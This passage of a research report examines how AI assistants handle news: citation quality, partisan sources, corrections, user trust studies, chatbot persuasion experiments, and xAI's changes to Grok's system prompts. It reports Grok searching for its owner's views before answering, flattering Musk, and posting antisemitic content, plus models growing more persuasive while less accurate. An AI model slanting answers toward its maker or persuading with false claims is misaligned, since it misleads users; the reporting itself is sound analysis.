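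The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the problem by applying the 45% figure to misrepresentation, because a correct answer with no link also counted as having a significant problem. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's own material, 15% contained serious inaccuracies that misrepresented it.

The broadcasters were also assessing uses of their own work, which made them good judges of whether a quotation was right. But they compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act, so they had reasons to be strict. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and some of that range may reflect how harshly each one marked. The journalists also didn't rate any human-written answers for comparison. On the other hand, the questions weren't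 designed to trick the assistants, and the organisers chose them too far ahead to include many stories that were still breaking.

Assistants may already have been improving. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in a smaller test in December 2024 to 37% in 2025. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some products in the first test and free ones in the second. The models tested are also old now. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the 2025 test and had moved to GPT-5 before the results came out. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but the following July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

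### What a good link does

With the study, the EBU and the BBC published a guide to fixing the problems. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) says that a good news answer is accurate, gives enough context, separates opinion from fact, and is clear about where its information comes from. For sources, it sets six requirements:

- they support every key claim;
- they are relevant to the question;
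- they contain the specific information for which the assistant cites them;
- users can easily find, open and check them;
- the answer attributes them correctly;
- the answer discloses their affiliations or partisanship where appropriate.

An assistant can fail any of these while appearing well sourced. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. Copilot supported an answer in English with a German documentary, which many of its readers could not have followed. Gemini once cited another conversation with Gemini. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that look thorough but don't support the text.

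Checking such an answer properly is slow. Some of the journalists needed several hours for a single response, even though checking was their job and they often knew the story. A link for each claim would help, especially if it opened at the relevant sentence, because readers could then check just the claim they cared about. If the answer ends with a list of twenty links instead, readers have to work out which page is supposed to support which claim.

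More impressive sourcing can be a bad sign. In May 2026 the evaluation company Forum AI published a study of more than 12,500 chatbot responses. That figure comes from Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of the company's experts. Forum AI said that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The links may not cause the errors, since complicated questions probably attract more of both. But a reader who judges answers by their number of links will trust some of the wrong ones most.

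A link may also lead to the wrong copy of an article. The Tow Center's test of March 2025, in which Perplexity retrieved blocked articles from National Geographic, was mainly about this problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* explains that researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

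The eight tools together got more than 60% of the queries wrong. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and that ChatGPT Search was completely right 28% of the time and completely wrong 57% of the time. ChatGPT signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Several tools invented links or cited republished copies. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a tool would cite that publisher's articles correctly.

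Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, so these rates don't show how often ordinary news answers were wrong. The test also predates the EBU's, and search tools have changed a great deal since. But the republished copies matter for corrections, because a publisher that corrects its own article usually can't correct the copies.

### Who is behind a source

Readers may need more than a working link to the right page. On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of chatbots' answers to questions about the midterms. They looked for citations of twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

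| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These rates are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, in which case Gemini and Meta AI would differ by a single answer. The prompts involved the twelve sites, so voters who asked about other races or subjects may have come across those sites much less often. The lack of disclosure is the stronger finding, because it was almost total and didn't depend on which chatbot wrote the answer.

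Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the chatbots.

When somebody has chosen an outlet's name to mislead, an assistant needs to say who runs the outlet as well as name it. Two sites called The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator covered the state's Senate race. In August the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local outlet, reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind the first and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the second. After that, an assistant could have found the owners with one extra search and written "according to The Alaska Navigator, which a Republican-aligned group runs".

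Sometimes nobody knows who owns a news site. Huo (2026), *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes NPR's investigation of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, while Google's products avoided promoting it. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives an example in which NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

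NPR could not find out who ran the sites, but an assistant could still give a useful warning. It could say that a site's owner is unknown and that every story on it concerns one candidate, which a reader can confirm in a minute. It could also look for a better source, as Google's products apparently did.

A third kind of site is open about what it covers but exists mainly for chatbots to find. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In the *Washington Post* tests it quotes, ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, then began linking to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A reader who saw only the name might have taken it for another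 nonprofit guide.

The same rule should apply to respectable sources with a stake in the story. Perplexity once quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president. None of these sources mentioned that constitutional changes had let him stay in office. Governments are often the right source for their own positions, but an assistant should tell readers when a government is its only source.

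An assistant that described the owner of every source would soon become tedious. It could describe owners only when they have an interest in the answer, as long as it applied that test equally to both sides. If it described One Nation's site as partisan but called a Democratic equivalent "a local outlet", the disclosure would be slanted.

### Ratings beside the answer

Readers can also buy this information separately. On 12 May 2026 NewsGuard announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would display its reliability ratings for news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have not built these ratings into the products themselves.

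NewsGuard sells these ratings, so it profits if people worry about chatbots' sources, and its own audit gives them a reason to worry. This conflict of interest is less of a problem for the audit than for the ratings, because anyone can repeat the audit by asking similar questions and opening the links. A rating involves more judgment, and readers have to trust whoever made it.

A rating beside a link is useful because readers see it before they decide whether to click, and because it comes from someone other than the company whose assistant chose the source. But the people who pay for such a tool were probably already suspicious. A rating also describes the whole site, so a high one doesn't show that the linked article contains the claim. And in an election, partisan sites can appear faster than anyone can rate them. The Alaska Independent, for example, registered its web address on 30 May,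 about five months before the vote.

Ratings also depend on the assistant identifying the source correctly. Axios reported that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian sites imitating them. If an answer credits the real newspaper in its text but links to the imitation, a rating on the link would expose the mistake, but without a link the reader can judge the source only by the real newspaper's reputation.

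### Dates, doubt and reasons

Many errors in the EBU study came from outdated pages. Copilot told the BBC, based on a 2006 article, that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". It told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 story, although Sweden's entry in 2024 had brought the number to 32. In one answer to Dutch journalists, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death.

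A date beside each link would have let readers catch the first two. An answer about a developing story needs to show when the source was last updated and when the assistant last checked it. An assistant that checks at three o'clock and finds only a report from half past one hasn't confirmed that nothing has happened since. The EBU's toolkit requires facts to be up to date, but its checklists have no item for showing when the assistant checked them.

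The toolkit requires an answer to convey the right degree of uncertainty. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation instead of saying "we don't know". Adding a caveat isn't always enough, because it can be the wrong one. Soon after the earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity later repeated the range and added that these figures "have not been officially confirmed", which made a computer forecast sound like a death toll awaiting official confirmation. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, commenting on a similar answer from Gemini, said the most accurate wording would have given the 35% and named the forecast model.

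The assistant should pass on any probability that a source gives. If there is none, it could offer its own estimate, such as "70% likely to be an accident", but this would be informative only if its past estimates had been well calibrated. Otherwise it is better to explain why there is doubt. "Only one witness has described the smoke" is much more useful to readers than "possibly", because they can see how strong the evidence is and what would strengthen it.

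An assistant's reasons are harder to check than its links or dates, because the reason it gives may not be why it made its choice. It might say it preferred an article for its detailed evidence when the outlet's name had made the difference, as it did for the models Khan and colleagues tested. A company can test for this by swapping the outlets' names and checking whether the choice and the stated reason change. A user can't do that, but can still judge whether the reason is a good one. The dock worker's presence at the port, for example, can be a good reason even if it didn't influence the model.

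Showing all this makes an answer longer, and an overloaded answer may be no easier to check than a bare one. The assistant could move owners, dates and reasons to a panel that opens with a tap, but the main doubt has to stay in the text because many readers will never open the panel.

### Correcting a private answer

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Once a company learns of such an error, it can stop its assistant from repeating the claim, but that doesn't help someone who has already read the answer and may be about to vote.

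When a newspaper prints a false accusation, it can publish a correction and attach it to the online article. Many of the original readers will miss the correction, but the person accused can point to it, other papers can report it, and anyone who finds the article later will see it. An assistant's answer usually exists only in one user's conversation, so there is no public article to correct.

The EBU observes that news organisations make the same kinds of errors as assistants but have established ways to identify, acknowledge and correct them. An error is hard to identify when hardly anyone sees it. After a court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after he was exonerated. They had begun the new investigation while his appeal was under way. A BBC journalist called the answer unfair to the police and said it would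 lead to an editorial complaint. The police could have complained if the BBC had published the answer, but they would probably never have learned of one given privately to a user, who had no reason to suspect the error.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have buttons for reporting a bad answer. These are useful when a user already knows about the mistake, but they don't help the person the answer describes or send a correction to others who received the same error. In September 2023, Google gave its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, a button that searched the web for the statements in an answer. It highlighted statements in one colour if it found similar content, and in another if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Such a search can catch an invented fact but not a falsehood that many sites have copied.

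Companies do fix their products after outsiders complain. Google fixed AI Mode's answer about the 2020 election within a day, and Microsoft's summaries stopped appearing for the searches where NPR had found them failing. These fixes change what later users see but don't correct answers already given.

An assistant can have an advantage over a newspaper because, if it searches the web again for the next user, it may pick up a publisher's correction within minutes, without anyone at the AI company doing anything. This works only if it finds the corrected page. After the AP withdrew its report about the missile in Poland, an assistant that retrieved one of the many copies of the original could have gone on blaming Russia.

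Earlier users are harder to reach, but a company could still notify many of them. Most assistants save conversations by default, and the company could also record which pages each answer relied on. If a publisher later corrected one of those pages, the company could mark the old answer and alert the user. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label their content for software, already includes a label for corrections, so an assistant could detect them if publishers used it. The system would miss people who had deleted their conversations or used a temporary one, and some users would dislike having software go back over what they had asked.

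Few errors would justify alerting the people who read them. A false accusation against a named person or a wrong voting deadline would, but a misspelling wouldn't. An Arizona voter who had read the wrong deadline for fixing a signature could still have met the real one if alerted in time. Correcting the answer only for later users would not have helped that voter.

Notices of this kind would also reduce the downside of waiting, because the assistant could go back to the user once it had a better answer. Paying users of ChatGPT have been able to schedule requests since January 2025, so someone who asked about the port at three could have the question run again at seven. But users have to think of doing this, and they won't if they believe they already have the answer.

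Companies could also publish a log of serious errors that their assistants gave to many people, with the dates, the correct information and a rough count of the answers affected. Journalists could then see whether the same kind of mistake kept happening, and people who had used a temporary conversation could check the log for corrections. It would need careful wording, because repeating a false accusation in full would spread it further. Instead, the entry could name the story, link to the accurate account and say only that earlier answers were wrong about who was responsible.

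## What users believe, check and trust

An alert about a wrong voting deadline helps only the voters who read it, and a link exposes a weak source only if someone checks where it leads. Surveys, interviews and experiments give some idea of how often people check an assistant's answers and what leads people to believe them.

### Who uses chatbots for news, and who trusts them

The polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Overall, 10% said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, reports that weekly use doubled to 14% in South Korea but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in the United Kingdom.

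Chatbots are most popular with people who follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used them for news each week, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. People who read several other outlets can catch some of a chatbot's mistakes. If chatbots spread to people with less interest in news, those users may catch fewer.

Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% said they trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among people who used them and 17% among those who didn't. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust in them, but people who trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey offers some support for the second, since about three quarters of Americans who didn't use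 chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a reason.

Pew also found in 2025 that about 9% of Americans got news this way often or sometimes, and another 16% did so rarely. Across both groups, just 24% found it easy to tell what was true, and about half said they at least sometimes came across news they thought was inaccurate. The last figure leaves out falsehoods that people believed, and it probably includes some accurate reports that they wrongly rejected.

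### How often people click

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to the original news sources. Just 4% said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

These are percentages of everyone in the survey, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used them for news, so the 4% is roughly four in ten users. The gap between chatbots and search engines therefore mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news, and doesn't show that chatbot users are less likely to click. But respondents were describing their own habits, and may have remembered clicking more often than they did.

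Users' reasons for clicking differed slightly. Among those who clicked, 51% of chatbot users wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to click to verify the news or find out about the source.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This can be useful when somebody has shared an unfamiliar site. It is a weaker check when the assistant picked the source, because it is then reviewing its own choice.

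### Knowing about errors and asking anyway

Interviews give a better idea of why people don't click on links. In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week, and watched them use chatbots. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* reports that interviewees took links as an assurance of accuracy and rarely felt the need to open them. Many worried about wrong or outdated answers, but nobody considered such errors a reason to stop using chatbots. They were much less forgiving of the news media, and many of those in India saw chatbots as neutral aggregators with little bias.

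Researchers at Northwestern University heard much the same from 20 people, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). All 20 preferred asking AI to going directly to a publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but found them convenient and thought them less biased. Some scanned the citations for names such as CNN and, without opening the link, trusted the answer because they trusted CNN. One of the researchers, Nick Hagar, said participants called this a "transitive property". The reasoning works only if the assistant has reported CNN's article correctly, and journalists who checked answers based on their own work often found that the assistant had misreported it.

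These samples are too small to show how common such attitudes are. CNTI also interviewed only people who were still using chatbots every week, which excluded anyone who had stopped using them after a bad answer.

If nothing depends on an answer, it can be reasonable to accept a quick one that is probably right. Northwestern's participants still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories. CNTI's interviewees checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought. The second habit misses errors that fit the user's assumptions, such as those an assistant makes when it goes along with a false premise. Several interviewees checked answers by asking a second chatbot, which may well repeat the same falsehood.

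### What links do to belief

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on whether links make people trust an answer more. In it, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Participants saw no links, one link or five. Some got links to relevant pages, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with relevant links most, but they still trusted answers with random links more than answers with none. Five links didn't increase trust any more than one did.

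Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, and did so for just under 10% of the answers that had links. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

A larger experiment by Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and gun control. Broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues may have found a difference because some participants noticed that a random address was unrelated to their question, whereas an invented link can look relevant. In Li and Aral's experiment, the effect of links also varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions,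 which did not include the one on gun control.

Links were also useful, because people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw AI answers without links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports studies in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. The researchers presumed junk or broken links would not have helped.

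In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave people pairs of answers, one of them objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. People chose the better answer more often when the researchers added an explanation, such as where each answer's information came from. But clear writing, practical usefulness and participants' existing beliefs also influenced their choices. Users normally have to judge a single answer, which is harder than comparing two.

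### More trust and better-placed trust

People can come to trust an assistant more without becoming better informed. Their trust is well placed when they believe the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. In the following invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Version of the assistant | Right answers believed (of 80) | Wrong answers believed (of 20) | All answers believed |
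|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 60 | 12 | 72% |
| Links that nobody opens | 70 | 16 | 86% |
| Links that people check | 68 | 4 | 72% |

When an assistant provides links that nobody opens, people believe ten more true claims and four more false ones than they would without links. That tradeoff may be good for sports results but bad for voting rules. When people check the links, they believe a third as many false claims as they would without links, but their overall trust in the assistant is no higher. A survey that measured only trust would therefore show no difference between having no links and having links that people check.

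The Reuters Institute's figure of 44% has the same limitation. It can't show whether users trust chatbots too much or too little, because the survey didn't compare their trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. A company that wants to know whether a feature helps has to show people both right and wrong answers and see which ones they believe.

### News brands, caveats and AI labels

The names of news outlets may affect belief even more than links do. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, around 25% when they were neutral about the source, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

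The survey was for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which would benefit if AI companies believed they needed its members' names. Part of the gap may also exist because people who trust news organisations are more trusting in general. An experiment that randomly put different outlets' names on the same answer would be a better test. The Northwestern interviews suggest that the effect is real, though it may be much smaller than in this survey. If the effect is real, a respected name makes an assistant's mistakes more believable as well as its correct answers.

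Expressing doubt usually lowers trust, as it should when the doubt is justified. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers to show how certain the model was, and people were less willing to trust or share those answers. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting has this effect whether the model's confidence is high or low. However, every highlighted answer marked low-confidence parts, either alone or alongside high-confidence ones, so the low-confidence highlights could explain the whole result.

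A misplaced caveat can do more harm than good by making people doubt correct statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI on a task unrelated to news. When the researchers hedged only statements they knew were wrong, acceptance of correct statements fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were on correct statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong statements it hedged fell less, from 57% to 41%. The numbers are small and chance could explain much of this, but they illustrate why adding "this may be inaccurate" to every answer doesn't help readers choose which answers to doubt.

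Labels that identify text as AI-generated are just as indiscriminate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a note saying ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered their rating of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made them less interested in the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it. The experiment ran in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI. The note had less effect on those who had first read an explanation of the technology.

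Labels can also change what people think of unlabelled material, as fact-check labels did in earlier research. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of labels on AI-generated images. People became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

The same research review mentions an experiment in which detailed disclosures about how a news organisation used AI led people to check sources more often, but lowered their trust and made them less likely to subscribe. More checking is good for readers, but a company that judges its product by trust or subscriptions would probably consider the disclosures a failure and remove them.

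### Conversations designed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how chatbots change opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 models. In each conversation, the researchers had told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

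The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

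The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check more than 466,000 of the claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | up 2.3 points (all models) | down from 78% to 62% (GPT-4o, March 2025 version) |
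| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 percentage points |

False claims did not make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the models made false claims because they ran short of good facts when producing as many supporting facts as possible.

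Newer models are more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. In the first experiment, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also had an advantage over debaters who had since trained against it, but this disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Those limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

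Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is the most important finding for news. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These effects are probably larger than those of ordinary use, because an assistant answering a question about the news is not normally told to persuade anyone, and a short answer contains far fewer claims. But 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, which turns an answer into a conversation. Companies also train assistants partly on which replies people prefer. If people prefer replies full of facts and can't tell which facts are wrong, this training could make an assistant more convincing and less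 accurate, even though nobody intended it to persuade.

### What each position needs from users

An assistant acting as a neutral conduit leaves the most work to users, who have to notice who is speaking, consider whether that source has a stake in the story, and open the link if they have doubts. The evidence suggests that many won't. CNTI's interviewees treated a link as a guarantee, and the participants studied by Ding and colleagues looked at the links for fewer than one answer in ten. After the port explosion, an assistant that wrote "a widely shared post blames a militant group" and linked to the post could make the accusation more believable, even though the link was only meant to show where the accusation came from.

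A cautious gatekeeper needs people to accept that there is no answer yet and then wait or find a better source, but none of these experiments tested whether they do. Only 1% of people rely mainly on AI for news, so most have somewhere else to look, and withholding an answer does fairly little harm for now. However, 35% of people who use chatbots for news say they like being able to get an answer to any question. Some of CNTI's interviewees also switched chatbots whenever they ran out of free questions, and they could just as easily switch after a refusal. The gatekeeper would then have protected them only if the next chatbot was equally careful.

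If the assistant acts as a transparent authority, users can simply believe its verdict and be well informed as long as it is right. When it is wrong, this approach relies on users to read the reasons and spot the weak step. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that safeguard look less reliable, because detailed reasons can persuade people even when the reasons are false. Users may do better with one reason they can judge without outside knowledge, such as the lack of a second witness, than with ten facts they would have to look up.

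## Who sets the rules and who is liable for the answer

Users can weigh the reasons in an answer, but the company writes the assistant's instructions, and the company's owner can have them changed in an afternoon. Grok is the best-documented example because its developer, xAI, publishes many of its system prompts and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, complains about Grok's answers in public.

### Grok and its owner

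In February 2025 users asked Grok to recite its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a post in which Babuschkin added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

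On 14 May, Grok's replies to posts about unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has also promoted. xAI again said that somebody had edited the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its prompts, review every change and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The next changes to Grok's prompt were official. An earlier version had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and another not to avoid politically incorrect views that Grok could substantiate. The instruction about the media is harmless if read narrowly, since an opinion column does have a point of view. But Grok had to decide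 what counted as subjective, and xAI had singled out the media as a group, regardless of an individual outlet's record.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. That permission seems the likely cause, but xAI also blamed a prompt line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in any of xAI's published prompts.

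Grok 4 came out the next day, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts, which it didn't do when asked about the best type of mango. No published instruction told it to search for Musk's views. xAI explained that when users asked what Grok "thought", the model inferred that it should agree with its maker. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer based on a range of sources. xAI added an instruction to reason independently and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

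The *New York Times* measured how much the prompts mattered by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, under successive versions of the prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives an example. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The June and July answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other about incidents, but such a change of measure can easily introduce a slant.

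By 11 July the new prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift, because the reporters could change the prompt and compare the answers. It is weaker evidence about news, since survey questions are mostly about opinions and the test did not score accuracy. xAI changed the answers after its owner complained about them. It could reply that it was correcting a lean to the left, but it had no published standard of neutrality by which anyone could tell when the correction was complete.

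### What the published prompts could show

Without the published prompts, the *Times* could not have rebuilt the old versions, and users would have had to guess whether the July tilt came from xAI or from a quirk of the model. Newspapers rarely give outsiders such a clear record of an owner's instructions.

The record still had large gaps. It omitted a line that xAI considered partly responsible for the antisemitic posts, and it didn't show who had asked for a change or why. Readers also couldn't use it to explain the searches for Musk's views, which came from the model's own reasoning about who had made it. And xAI copied its prompts into the public archive by hand, so outsiders had to trust that the archive matched the running product. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. He also passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version costing $300 a month,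 would not display its prompt, but he couldn't establish whether xAI was hiding the prompt or it had failed to appear on screen.

Later evidence about Grok is mixed. In November 2025, four months after xAI promised to stop it from deferring to Musk, its answers described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts. In 2026 Grok did well on the BBC-based questions and in NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites, but neither test would detect the kind of tilt the *Times* measured.

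Newspaper owners have long set their papers' politics, and US law protects their right to do so. A defender of Musk can fairly ask why he should have less freedom than Rupert Murdoch. One answer is that people who buy a paper with well-known politics can take them into account, whereas xAI promises "political neutrality" and a "maximally truth-seeking" assistant. If Musk wants a conservative assistant, he could say so, and readers could judge its answers with that in mind.

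### Governments and the answers they want

Governments have more ways to put pressure on an AI company than its users do. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

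The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts. They must also obtain an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including details of system prompts and bias tests. The memorandum sets no minimum score for models, so a good deal depends on how officials interpret the documents.

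It is reasonable to ask for truthfulness and disclosed judgments, but the order takes its examples of ideology from one side. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma and lists systemic racism among its concepts. Researchers have studied systemic racism as one explanation for why police stop black drivers more often, but a company that wants government business now has a reason to play it down when a user asks about those stops. The order doesn't cover assistants sold to the public, but companies usually build their public and government products on the same models.

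Enforcement also depends on whether people trust the government to apply the order evenly. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government, saying it failed the order's test. A month later the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar deals for a dollar or less, so the offer isn't proof of favouritism.

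In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the rankings were a deceptive business practice. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank the presidents.

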